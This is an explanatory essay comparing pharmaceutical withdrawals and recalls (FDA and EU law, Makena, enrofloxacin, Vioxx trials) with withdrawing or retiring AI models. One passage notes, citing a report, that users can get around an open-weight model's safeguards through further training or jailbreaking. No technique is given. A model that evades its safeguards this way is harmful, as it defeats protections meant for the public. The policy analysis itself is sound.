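# Withdrawing AI models from use: what drug withdrawals and product recalls can teach

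## What does it mean to withdraw a product, and what would it mean for an AI model?

To withdraw a product is to end its lawful supply after it has gone on the market. Governments have withdrawn medicines, pesticides, toys and electrical goods for decades, often because evidence of harm emerged after the first sale. Each kind of product has its own laws, which differ considerably in how much proof an agency needs and how quickly it may act. Artificial intelligence has very little of this history, and the nearest thing to a precedent came in June 2026, when the US government forced offline Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

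### Withdrawal, recall, suspension and restricted distribution

In everyday speech, people don't clearly distinguish between withdrawal, recall, suspension and restricted distribution. Withdrawal stops supply but doesn't affect what people have already bought. If a pharmacy chain has to stop selling a cough syrup, customers keep the bottles they have at home. In a recall, the maker retrieves or repairs products already sold, as when a carmaker writes to owners and replaces a faulty airbag free of charge. Suspension temporarily stops supply or use while someone investigates or fixes the problem, as when an aviation authority grounds a type of aircraft until engineers have inspected it. Under restricted distribution, the product stays on sale, but only to approved users or under set conditions. Some pesticides, for example, are sold only to people with a licence to spray them.

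Legal texts use the same words more narrowly, and sometimes in unexpected ways. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), which covers consumer goods in general but not medicines, pesticides or aircraft, a recall aims to get back a product that consumers already have, while a withdrawal aims to keep a product still in the supply chain from reaching them. American drug and food law distinguishes the terms differently. In the eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers unlawful and would take legal action against. Correction includes repair, relabelling and inspection on the spot, so a recall can leave every unit where it is. The same rules reserve the term "market withdrawal" for a removal that involves a minor violation or none, such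 as the routine rotation of old stock. The American term therefore describes the harmless case, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would expect.

### What a frontier model is, and who holds it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program, analyse documents and do many other tasks, whereas older AI software did one job. "Frontier" is a relative label, so a model can leave the frontier without changing, because developers have released better ones. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses a similar term. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

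Developers train a model through an automated process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review that grew out of a summit of governments, describes the weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are data in files, so anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing.

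A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, and its weights stay there. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive a copy of the model. The developer can add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers, and can adjust it at any time. To withdraw the model, the developer and any cloud companies that serve it under contract stop answering requests.

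When a developer shuts down a hosted model, supply and use end together. Users hold no copies to retrieve, so withdrawal and recall, which are separate steps for a car, become one act. The EU AI Act's definition of recall fits this case better than older product law does because it includes "disabling the use" of an AI system. That definition covers the finished services people use, and Article 3 has no equivalent for the general-purpose models inside them. A shutdown can also be more abrupt than a drug withdrawal. A company that has built its software on a hosted model loses the model immediately, whereas a patient may have some tablets left and can see a doctor about a substitute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulation could learn from the FDA, treats this dependence as a danger in itself, because a single failure in one model could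 spread through all the applications that rely on it. The developer can switch the model back on after a shutdown unless it deletes the weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can take down the download page and a hosting site can delete its copy, which together amount to a withdrawal, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern these models, states that they "cannot be recalled" after release, and that users can get around the built-in safeguards through further training or jailbreaking (writing prompts that defeat the safeguards). The same applies to a hosted model whose weights are leaked or stolen.

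This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind the frontier. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap at less than a year and shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months, although that figure comes from a 2025 analysis. Which models a government can switch off therefore depends first on where the weights are, and only then on what the law allows.

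### Withdrawal for safety and commercial retirement

Developers also take models out of service for reasons unrelated to danger. A newer model does the same work better or more cheaply while the old one ties up expensive chips, so the developer announces a date after which the old one will be unavailable. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, once its main model, in favour of newer ones. The closest match in drug and food law is stock rotation, which the FDA classes as a "market withdrawal".

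Retirement and a safety withdrawal look identical to an engineer, since in both cases the servers stop running the model. They differ in the reason and in who may reverse the decision. A developer can retire a model without evidence, on a date it chooses, and bring it back the next week if customers complain. In a safety withdrawal, someone has made a finding about harm, and the developer needs permission, or at least a changed finding, before it resumes supply. A list of retired models therefore isn't a record of safety action. It could even conceal safety concerns, because a developer worried about a model might retire it early and present this as an upgrade, so that nobody has to decide whether the model was dangerous.

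AI policy has no settled vocabulary for this either. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that regulators compel developers and hosts to "restrict, suspend or retire" a model when harm, misuse or security weaknesses are discovered. It used "retire" to mean a compulsory removal for safety.

### Why the question arises

Even without accidents or misuse, governments might have to decide whether to withdraw models if they agreed to an international limit on AI training. Many proposals for such a limit include a compute cap, which restricts the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) envisages a cap that rises in steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals into three tasks, all concerning chips: monitoring known chips, controlling new ones and finding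 hidden ones. But when an agreement took effect, some models trained above the cap would already exist, and states would have to let them stay or remove them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let them stay. Its draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs), and it notes that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, were trained with about four and five times that amount. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely through use, states would need controls on use as well as on training. States would then need a standard for deciding which models to remove. The cap would be a poor one, because it measures how much computation went into training a model, not how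 dangerous the model is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a new model trained exactly at the cap would be as capable as one trained two years earlier at nine times the cap, and a rule that removed every model trained above the cap would remove the older model but leave the new one in use.

### A drug, a car and a hosted model as objects

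Regulators that already remove products could offer a better standard, but their rules were developed for particular kinds of object. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that examined the idea of an "FDA for AI", describes a drug as "a fixed object" and AI systems as inherently variable. Evidence about a drug continues to apply because next year's tablet is the same as this year's. A developer can alter a hosted model overnight, by training it further or changing its safeguards, so a regulator's evidence may concern a version that nobody runs any more. The developer can also repair a fault for every user at once, which no drug company can do.

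Approval before sale also differs. The FDA examines a drug's safety and efficacy before anyone may sell it. For AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law.

| | Drug | Car | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or changeable | Fixed | Hardware largely fixed; the maker can change the software | Changeable at any time, for all users at once |
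| Physical or copied | Physical; patients use up the units | Physical; units last for years and change owners | Weights are files, easy to copy; users get access and no copy |
| Approved beforehand | Yes, for stated uses | In the EU, yes; in the US the maker certifies its own cars | Mostly not |
| When supply stops | Patients keep what they have | Cars stay on the road | Use stops too |

### Seven points of comparison

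Any system for removing products has to specify what triggers action, what evidence is needed, who bears the burden of proof, who decides, how fast to act, what remedy follows, and how the product can return to use.

What triggers a withdrawal depends on who is monitoring for harm. The AI Now Institute distinguishes passive surveillance, in which doctors, insurers and drug companies report incidents to the FDA, from active surveillance, in which the agency searches electronic health records for patterns of harm. When the institute wrote in 2024, American enforcement against AI systems had neither on any scale, and it tended to begin with press coverage, outside audits, whistleblowers or consumer complaints.

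The evidence needed to withdraw a product depends on what must be proved. Under the European Union's consumer rules, a safe product carries no risk, or only the minimum compatible with its use. The FDA weighs harm against benefit, so a drug with severe side effects can stay on sale if it treats a worse disease. The agency can weigh the two because each drug has stated uses, and because it agrees in advance with the maker on "end points", the measured outcomes that count as success. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and the AI Now Institute doubts that anyone can evaluate one for safety and efficacy in the same way. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

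When data are thin, the burden of proof can decide the case, because the party that has to produce the evidence loses if it is lacking. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker bears this burden, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a pre-approval process that would place it on AI developers too. That leaves open who should bear it once millions of people are using the product. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA's own powers weaker at that stage.

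An agency, a court, a minister or the maker itself may decide to withdraw a product. Under the eCFR definitions, the firm carries out a recall, sometimes at the FDA's request. Withdrawing an AI model involves more parties, since cloud companies and hosting sites also control access to models.

How fast a regulator should move depends on how it grades the danger. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, as well as cases where the probability of serious harm is remote. Class III means harm is unlikely. This scale suits a contaminated batch of medicine better than the danger people most fear from frontier models, a small chance of harm to very large numbers of people, because a remote chance of serious harm falls into Class II however many people it might reach. The European Union's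 consumer rules have a looser category, "serious risk", for any risk that requires rapid intervention, including one whose effects are not immediate.

Remedies range from a new label to a complete stop, and a regulator that can only order a complete stop may hesitate to do so. The product's return gets less attention than other parts of a withdrawal. A suspension implies that the product can return, but someone still has to specify what the maker must show and who will check it. Restoring a hosted model is technically trivial because the weights are still on the servers, so the length of the suspension depends almost entirely on how soon the developer can meet those requirements.

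## When may a drug regulator take an approved drug off the market?

The FDA can withdraw a drug without proving that it harms anyone. It needs new evidence that undermines its original case for approving the drug, and the maker must then prove safety again. This standard of evidence is fairly low, but the procedure is slow because the maker can ask for a hearing and can usually keep selling the drug until the FDA decides. European law has a broader test, which is whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks.

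### The grounds in American law

Because a new drug needs the FDA's approval before sale, the agency removes it by withdrawing that approval. The grounds are in section 505(e) of the U.S. Congress's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as later amended, which lawyers also cite as 21 U.S.C. 355(e). The FDA must withdraw approval if it finds any of the following:

- Clinical experience, tests or other scientific data show that the drug is unsafe under the conditions of use for which the agency approved it.
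- New evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe" under those conditions.
- New information, taken together with the old, leaves a lack of substantial evidence that the drug has the effect its label claims.
- The maker did not file required patent information within 30 days of a written notice.
- The application contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

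The FDA may also withdraw approval on three other grounds, but does not have to: the maker keeps poor records, refuses to let inspectors see them or fails to file required reports; the factory's methods cannot guarantee the drug's quality; or the label is false or misleading. In the last two cases, the maker first gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* adds other grounds, such as leaving a relevant study out of the application without explanation. Many of these grounds protect the FDA's evidence rather than directly addressing danger. The FDA relies on data from the maker and cannot judge a drug properly if the maker hides or falsifies them.

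The regulator must give the maker notice and an opportunity for a hearing before withdrawing approval on any ground. The one exception is an imminent hazard to public health, when the Secretary of Health and Human Services may suspend approval first and offer the hearing afterwards.

### "Unsafe" and "not shown to be safe"

The first two grounds sound alike but require different findings. To call a drug unsafe, the FDA needs data showing that it is dangerous when used as approved. To call it "not shown to be safe", the agency needs only to find that the evidence no longer proves it is safe.

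Suppose the FDA approves a drug based on trials in which no patient suffered liver damage, and doctors later report a dozen cases of liver failure among people taking it. Some of the patients drank heavily and others took several medicines, so nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible. The FDA would struggle to show that the drug is unsafe, but it could argue that the trials are no longer enough to show that the drug is safe.

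This second ground requires new evidence, so the agency can't use it to withdraw a drug merely because a new official reads the old file differently. But the Act defines new evidence broadly, to include tests by methods that did not exist when the drug was approved or that nobody then thought applicable. A better test can therefore lead the agency to reconsider an old approval even though the drug has not changed.

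### How the burden of proof moves to the maker

The clearest account of who must prove what comes from a case about enrofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold for poultry under the name Baytril. The FDA's veterinary centre concluded that its use bred resistant strains of Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, and that people caught these strains from poultry. Related antibiotics might then fail to cure those people. The case fell under the part of the Act that covers animal drugs, whose "not shown to be safe" clause has almost the same wording as the one for human medicines.

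Bayer objected that the centre had to show harm to human health. The head of the FDA rejected this in the *Final Decision of the Commissioner* (2005). Only the "unsafe" ground requires the centre to show harm. On the other ground, the centre had to supply "a reasonable basis from which serious questions about the ultimate safety" of the drug could be inferred. The Commissioner took this standard from a 1979 FDA decision on DES, a synthetic hormone, and relied on two judgments of a federal appeals court, *Hess & Clark v. FDA* (1974) and *Rhone-Poulenc v. FDA* (1980). Once the centre had raised serious questions, Bayer had to show with adequate tests that the drug was safe.

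In legal terms, the centre had a burden of production, meaning that it had to put forward enough evidence for the case to proceed. Bayer had the burden of persuasion, meaning that it had to convince the person deciding and would lose if the evidence left that person unsure. Bayer argued that the centre should have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it was more likely than not to be right. The Commissioner applied that standard only to individual findings of fact. Together, the facts had to establish a serious question about safety, which is much less than proof of harm.

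Bayer also proposed a set of tests that every study would have to pass before the Commissioner could rely on it. The Commissioner refused and judged the centre's evidence as a whole. Judging evidence this way makes it hard for a company to keep a drug on the market by finding a separate flaw in each study.

The arrangement is hard on makers, since no number of tests can completely rule out harm. The best defence is that the maker accepted this burden when it first applied for approval, and serious new doubts return the drug to the position it was in then. This argument is weaker for products that never needed approval, such as most AI models, so a legislature that wanted their developers to bear the burden after release would have to say so explicitly.

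The FDA weighs benefit against risk for human medicines, so the enrofloxacin case is a poor guide to that part of human drug law. The Commissioner refused to consider the drug's economic benefits, and even its alleged benefits to human health, because the law on animal drugs did not allow it.

### From a safety report to a court

A case often starts with reports of harm. Under FDA rules, a drug's maker must report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected (not mentioned on the label) within 15 calendar days of learning about it. If FDA staff see a pattern, they can take the question to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who discuss the evidence in public and hold a vote that does not bind the agency.

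If the staff still want the drug withdrawn, they send the maker a notice that states the grounds and offers a hearing. The maker can accept the withdrawal or ask for the hearing. After the hearing, the Commissioner or an official acting in the Commissioner's place decides the matter and issues an order, which must state the findings behind the decision. The maker can then challenge the order in a federal court of appeals.

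Farmers could lawfully use enrofloxacin for almost five years after the FDA proposed withdrawing it. The agency issued its notice in October 2000, and Bayer requested a hearing within a month. The FDA granted the hearing in February 2002, witnesses were cross-examined in spring 2003, an administrative law judge at the agency ruled against Bayer in March 2004, and the Commissioner issued a decision in July 2005 (FDA, 2005). Bayer then had 60 days to appeal to a court, and the withdrawal took effect on 12 September, according to Germany's federal institute for risk assessment (BfR, 2005). Bayer and industry groups asked for more time so that poultry producers could look for alternatives. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Bayer pulls Baytril* (2005) reports that the FDA refused, and Bayer stopped distribution.

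### Makena: approval on a prediction

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how the same principles apply when the doubt is about whether a drug works. The FDA approved it through accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious conditions lacking good treatments. Normally a maker must show that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, or that it affects a surrogate endpoint known to predict such a benefit. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For accelerated approval, the effect on the surrogate endpoint need only be "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit, according to an FDA presentation on Makena. In return, the maker must run a confirmatory trial after approval to check whether the drug provides that benefit.

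The FDA approved Makena based on an intermediate clinical endpoint, an effect on the patient that doctors can measure earlier than the final benefit. In the first trial, women who received the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy. The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill, and it was not designed to measure that. The FDA judged that later births would probably mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to check.

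The second trial enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the first. It found no statistically significant effect on the babies' health or on the timing of birth. The finding on timing cast doubt on the earlier result that had led to the drug's approval. Most of the dates below come from *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), by the FDA official who presided over the hearing. BioPharma Dive dates the second trial to 2019.

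| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval and requires a confirmatory trial |
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial finds no benefit |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal and offers a hearing |
| 14 October 2020 | The maker requests a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the request |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place and an advisory committee votes |
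| 19 January 2023 | Witten recommends withdrawal |
| 6 April 2023 | The Commissioner and the Chief Scientist withdraw approval, with immediate effect |

The rules for accelerated approvals already provided for "expedited" withdrawal. The maker had only 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its data. Yet the case took two and a half years from proposal to decision. The hearing lasted three days, but two years passed before it opened. The maker got extra time to file its data, the acting Commissioner stepped aside because she had worked on the case before, and Witten had to settle disputes over documents and recruit a suitable committee.

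### What the two sides argued

Everyone at the hearing agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and the committee voted 15 to 0 on that point. The committee then voted on whether the available evidence showed that Makena prevented premature birth. Thirteen members voted no, one voted yes and one abstained. The member who abstained explained that nobody could say the drug was ineffective either. Another member agreed that there was no proof of ineffectiveness but voted no because the evidence left everyone as uncertain as they had been before any study. This member's reasoning fits the law better, because the FDA had to show that proof of effectiveness was lacking, and a drug about which "we just don't know" meets that test.

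The maker, Covis Pharma, argued that the second trial had tested the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States and faced a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first trial. Covis found a group of 87 higher-risk women in the second trial who seemed to benefit, and it offered to limit the label to such patients while it ran another study. The FDA's drug centre replied that it had looked for an effect in every subgroup chosen in advance and had found none. Witten sided with the centre. The 87 women made up about five per cent of the trial, and Covis called its analysis "hypothesis generating", meaning that it suggested an effect to test but did not prove one.

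Either failure was enough for withdrawal, but the law says only that the FDA "may" withdraw an accelerated approval. The committee therefore also considered whether Makena should stay on sale during a new trial, which Covis Pharma expected to take four to six years. In a Covis survey of healthcare providers, 80 per cent said they would probably recommend that a patient join a placebo-controlled study if Makena was still approved, against 15 per cent if the FDA had withdrawn it. Most of the committee instead expected recruitment to be harder with the drug on sale, because few women would risk being given a placebo when a doctor could prescribe Makena. The patient representative said that she would have found a way to get the drug. The committee voted 14 to 1 against keeping it on the market. Witten agreed that a trial would be harder with Makena on sale, but thought that the decision depended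 mainly on the drug's benefit and risk.

The argument about fairness was harder to answer. Premature birth is more common among Black women, and Makena was the only approved treatment. Some speakers objected to a withdrawal based on a trial conducted mainly among white European women. Others thought high-risk patients deserved better evidence rather than a lower standard. Witten found no sign in either trial that the drug worked better for Black women, and accepted the centre's argument that keeping an ineffective drug on the market could discourage work on a better one.

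Makena also had known side effects, including blood clots. The FDA's drug centre reasoned in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) that any risk is too high for a drug with no demonstrated benefit. The centre also asked whether it would have approved Makena in 2011 if it had had the results of both trials, and concluded that it would not. This question is a useful test for any withdrawal because it gives a product no advantage for already being on the market.

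The order also covered the generic versions. FDA acknowledged in its announcement that the makers had already shipped some stock, and advised patients with questions to talk to their healthcare provider. For other products, this would be called a withdrawal without a recall.

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress shortened the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. The maker no longer gets the kind of hearing held for Makena. Instead, the FDA must notify the maker, explain its reasons, and offer it a meeting and a written appeal to the Commissioner or to a senior official who took no part in proposing the withdrawal. The public can comment, and the FDA must consult an advisory committee if the maker asks for one and no committee has yet advised on the issue. The change did not apply to cases already under way,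 and drugs with ordinary approval keep the older, slower procedure.

### The European test

European drug law makes an unfavourable balance of risks and benefits a ground for acting against an approved drug. Article 116 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), in the version in force at the end of 2020, requires national authorities to suspend, revoke or vary a drug's authorisation if the drug is harmful, lacks therapeutic efficacy, has an unfavourable risk-benefit balance, or differs from its declared composition. Varying an authorisation means changing its terms, for instance by removing an approved use.

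Under the Directive, a drug lacks efficacy only if the authority concludes that it cannot produce therapeutic results. That is a stronger claim than the FDA had to make about Makena, and several members of its committee would have refused to make it. A European authority in the FDA's position would probably have relied on the benefit-risk balance instead, arguing that known side effects outweigh an undemonstrated benefit, and would have reached the same result. FDA Commissioner Robert Califf used almost the same reasoning when he called a favourable benefit-risk assessment the touchstone of approval.

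Revoking an authorisation removes the permission to sell a drug. A separate article of the European Union Directive also requires member states to prohibit the drug's supply and take it off the market, on largely the same grounds. Authorities may suspend or revoke an authorisation only on the grounds listed in the Directive.

Many European drugs are authorised separately in each country, so two authorities could read the same reports and reach opposite conclusions. To resolve this, a member state or the European Commission can send a safety concern to the European Medicines Agency, in a procedure called a referral. The agency's drug safety committee reviews the evidence and recommends whether to keep, change, suspend or revoke the authorisations. The final decision applies in every member state concerned. There is an urgent version of the procedure for serious safety problems.

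### Why makers usually withdraw drugs themselves

Few companies fight for as long as Bayer or Covis did. More often the maker gives up the approval or stops selling the drug before the agency has to order a withdrawal. Makena's hearing was only the second under the accelerated approval rules, after one on the cancer drug Avastin, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Makena Follows Avastin’s Path With US FDA Hearing On Accelerated Approval Withdrawal*.

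Under FDA rules, the agency can tell a drug's maker that a problem seems serious enough for the drug to leave the market, and ask the maker to waive the hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. If the maker agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval and publishes a short notice with both sides' views of the reasons. The agency avoids years of argument, and the maker avoids a contested public decision that people suing the company might use against it.

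The maker usually makes this choice under pressure. It knows that the FDA can start formal proceedings, in which the maker will have to prove the drug is safe once the agency has raised serious questions. The agency can also warn the public, and sales may collapse before it orders a withdrawal. Covis reported that use of the treatment had fallen by 45 per cent since the second trial was published, while Makena was still fully approved.

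A company can also offer to withdraw a drug voluntarily to buy time. Covis first offered to withdraw Makena if its proposed new trial went badly. Fortune (2023) reported that it later proposed to wind down sales over several months so that women already taking the drug could finish their treatment. The FDA refused both offers and ended the approval at once. According to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, the FDA's drug centre said that a formal order would be more certain than a promise to withdraw later, and would remove the generic versions at the same time.

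Voluntary withdrawal also leaves less of a public record, since no official has to weigh the evidence and explain a decision. A company might withdraw a drug in one country without giving a reason and keep selling it elsewhere. European Union law requires companies to tell the authorities why they are withdrawing a product or interrupting its sale. A similar duty on AI developers would help the authorities tell which models were withdrawn for safety and which were retired for commercial reasons.

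### How long withdrawals take, and on what evidence

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied how much evidence regulators and companies around the world have had in practice when withdrawing drugs. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books, and found 644 withdrawn products. Excluding herbal and over-the-counter products, commercial withdrawals and a few special cases left 462, nearly all first withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. For each product, they looked up the first published report of the harm and graded the best evidence available before the year of withdrawal.

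Half of the drugs stayed on the market for at least six years after the first report. For drugs launched after 1960 the median delay was three years. Reports of harm have been appearing sooner after launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports did not lead to faster action. Part of the apparent improvement may be an artefact, because the study ended in 2014 and could not have recorded a fifteen-year delay for a drug launched in 2005.

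The evidence was mostly weak. For 71 per cent of the drugs, the best evidence was what the study classes as case reports. These are mostly doctors' accounts of individual patients, but the category also includes some studies that compare patients with and without the harm. Randomised trials were the best evidence for 6 per cent of the drugs, and systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, for about 1 per cent. The share that relied on case reports fell from 85 per cent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64 per cent for those launched in the 1990s. It was 35 per cent for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, but that group contained only 26 products.

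These figures show that authorities and companies have often acted without conclusive proof. They do not show that case reports are usually enough for a withdrawal, because the study left out drugs that attracted similar reports and stayed on sale. They also do not show how many of the withdrawals were mistakes. Countries disagreed about the same drugs. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and only 43 were withdrawn worldwide. Onakpoya and colleagues attributed this partly to the difficulty of proving that a drug caused the harm. They recommended common guidelines on when to withdraw a drug, and formal studies soon after the first suspicion, with temporary suspensions or restrictions as an option.

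## How much evidence of harm did it take in the cases of Vioxx and Avandia?

Most drug withdrawals have been based on doctors' reports about individual patients. But Vioxx, a painkiller, and Avandia, a diabetes drug, had both been tested in large randomised trials, and experts still disagreed about them for years. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, four years after a trial first linked it to heart attacks. European regulators took Avandia off the market in 2010 because of a suspected heart risk, but the evidence for that risk later weakened.

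### VIGOR and the choice of comparator

Vioxx is the brand name of rofecoxib. Older painkillers in the same family, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two enzymes called COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach lining, so long-term users can develop ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib mainly blocks COX-2. It went on sale after the FDA approved it in May 1999, according to the agency's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

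Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to find out whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose, 50 mg a day, was twice the maximum that the FDA had approved for long-term use. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 for those on naproxen. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year, so 100 patient-years could be 100 patients for a year or 200 for six months.)

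But heart attacks were more common on Vioxx than on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues gave only percentages, 0.4 per cent on Vioxx and 0.1 per cent on naproxen, and presented the gap as a reduction among the naproxen patients. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by editors of the journal that had published the trial, gives the counts. The submitted data included 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, but left out three more on Vioxx. With the full count of 20 against 4, the risk was five times as high on Vioxx.

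Curfman and colleagues cited a memorandum showing that at least two of the trial's authors knew about the three omitted heart attacks more than four months before publication. Merck answered that they happened after the preset cut-off date for counting heart attacks. But the investigators counted stomach events for another month, which favoured Vioxx when benefit and harm were compared. The omission lowered the overall relative risk only from 5 to 4.25, but it gave more support to the article's reassuring claim that the extra heart attacks were concentrated among patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. With the missing cases included, the other patients had 12 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. That difference could still have been due to chance, but it was harder to dismiss.

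VIGOR had no placebo group, presumably because people with painful arthritis could not go without treatment for most of a year. Drazen (2005) explained that the result could therefore mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or that the difference was due to chance. The first two explanations were both biologically plausible. Early evidence suggested that drugs like Vioxx reduced prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots. Naproxen hinders clotting, as aspirin does, so it might have protected the heart.

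Naproxen's protective effect seems too small to explain the whole gap in heart attacks in VIGOR. To do so, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. In November 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and found that naproxen users had about 14 per cent fewer heart attacks, or 25 per cent fewer at the upper end of the estimate. If naproxen prevented a quarter of heart attacks, patients on a harmless drug would have 1.3 times as many as patients on naproxen, far below the fivefold difference in VIGOR. Most of the pooled studies came out in 2002 or later, so nobody could have used them to settle the question when VIGOR ended.

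The argument hardly mattered to a patient choosing between the two drugs. Unless the result was due to chance, a patient was more likely to have a heart attack on Vioxx than on naproxen, whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. A comparison with naproxen measures marginal risk, the risk a product adds beyond what the alternatives already pose, while a comparison with placebo measures the drug's own effect. A regulator needs both comparisons for AI models too, because testing a model only against a rival would show no added danger if both were equally dangerous.

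VIGOR's figures also allowed a rough comparison of benefit and risk. Severe stomach complications fell from 1.4 to 0.6 per 100 patient-years. Serious clotting events, which include heart attacks, rose from 0.70 to 1.67, according to Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study*. At that dose, Vioxx prevented 0.8 severe stomach complications per 100 patient-years and came with almost one additional serious clotting event.

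### The 2002 label

An FDA advisory committee discussed VIGOR in February 2001. That September the agency warned Merck for playing down the heart risk in its promotion, according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*. The label changed to include the VIGOR findings on heart attacks and strokes in April 2002, seventeen months after the trial became public.

Sales kept growing after the label changed. Worldwide sales reached 2.5 billion dollars in 2003, and in the first quarter of 2004 they were 30 per cent higher than a year earlier. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an article in an Australian medical journal, recounts that on 7 September 2004 Merck's Australian company faxed doctors a letter to reassure them about the drug's safety for the heart. Three weeks later Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

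### APPROVe, the trial that ended sales

The decisive evidence came from a Merck trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The participants did not need a painkiller, so the investigators could give half of them a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported on 2,586 people assigned to 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for three years. Committees of specialists who did not know who had taken Vioxx checked every suspected heart attack, stroke or other serious clot.

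Such events were confirmed in 46 patients on Vioxx during 3,059 patient-years, and in 26 on placebo during 3,327. The rate was 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, so the risk on Vioxx was about 1.92 times as high (the relative risk). The absolute increase was 0.72 events per 100 patient-years. That is one extra event for every 139 patient-years, or one for about every 46 people who took the drug for three years.

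The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was wide. The true increase could have been as low as 0.19 per 100 patient-years or as high as 1.25, which is one extra event in about 530 patient-years or one in 80. Bresalier and colleagues also split the trial into two halves. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

| Period | Vioxx, events per 100 patient-years | Placebo | Extra events | Relative risk | Patient-years per extra event |
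|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.92 | 139 |
| Months 0–18 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 500 |
| Months 19–36 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 4.45 | 75 |

Merck said that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. The table supports this less than it seems to. Between the first half and the second, the rate on Vioxx rose by 0.38 and the rate on placebo fell by 0.75, so about two thirds of the widening gap came from the drop in the placebo group. Only six people in that group had an event in the second half, and there is no obvious reason for the risk on placebo to fall as people age. Bresalier and colleagues split the trial after seeing the results, and the figures for the first half are also compatible with a doubled risk. *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, which reported a later trial among cancer patients,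 found a relative risk of 2.66 against placebo and concluded that even short-term treatment could be harmful.

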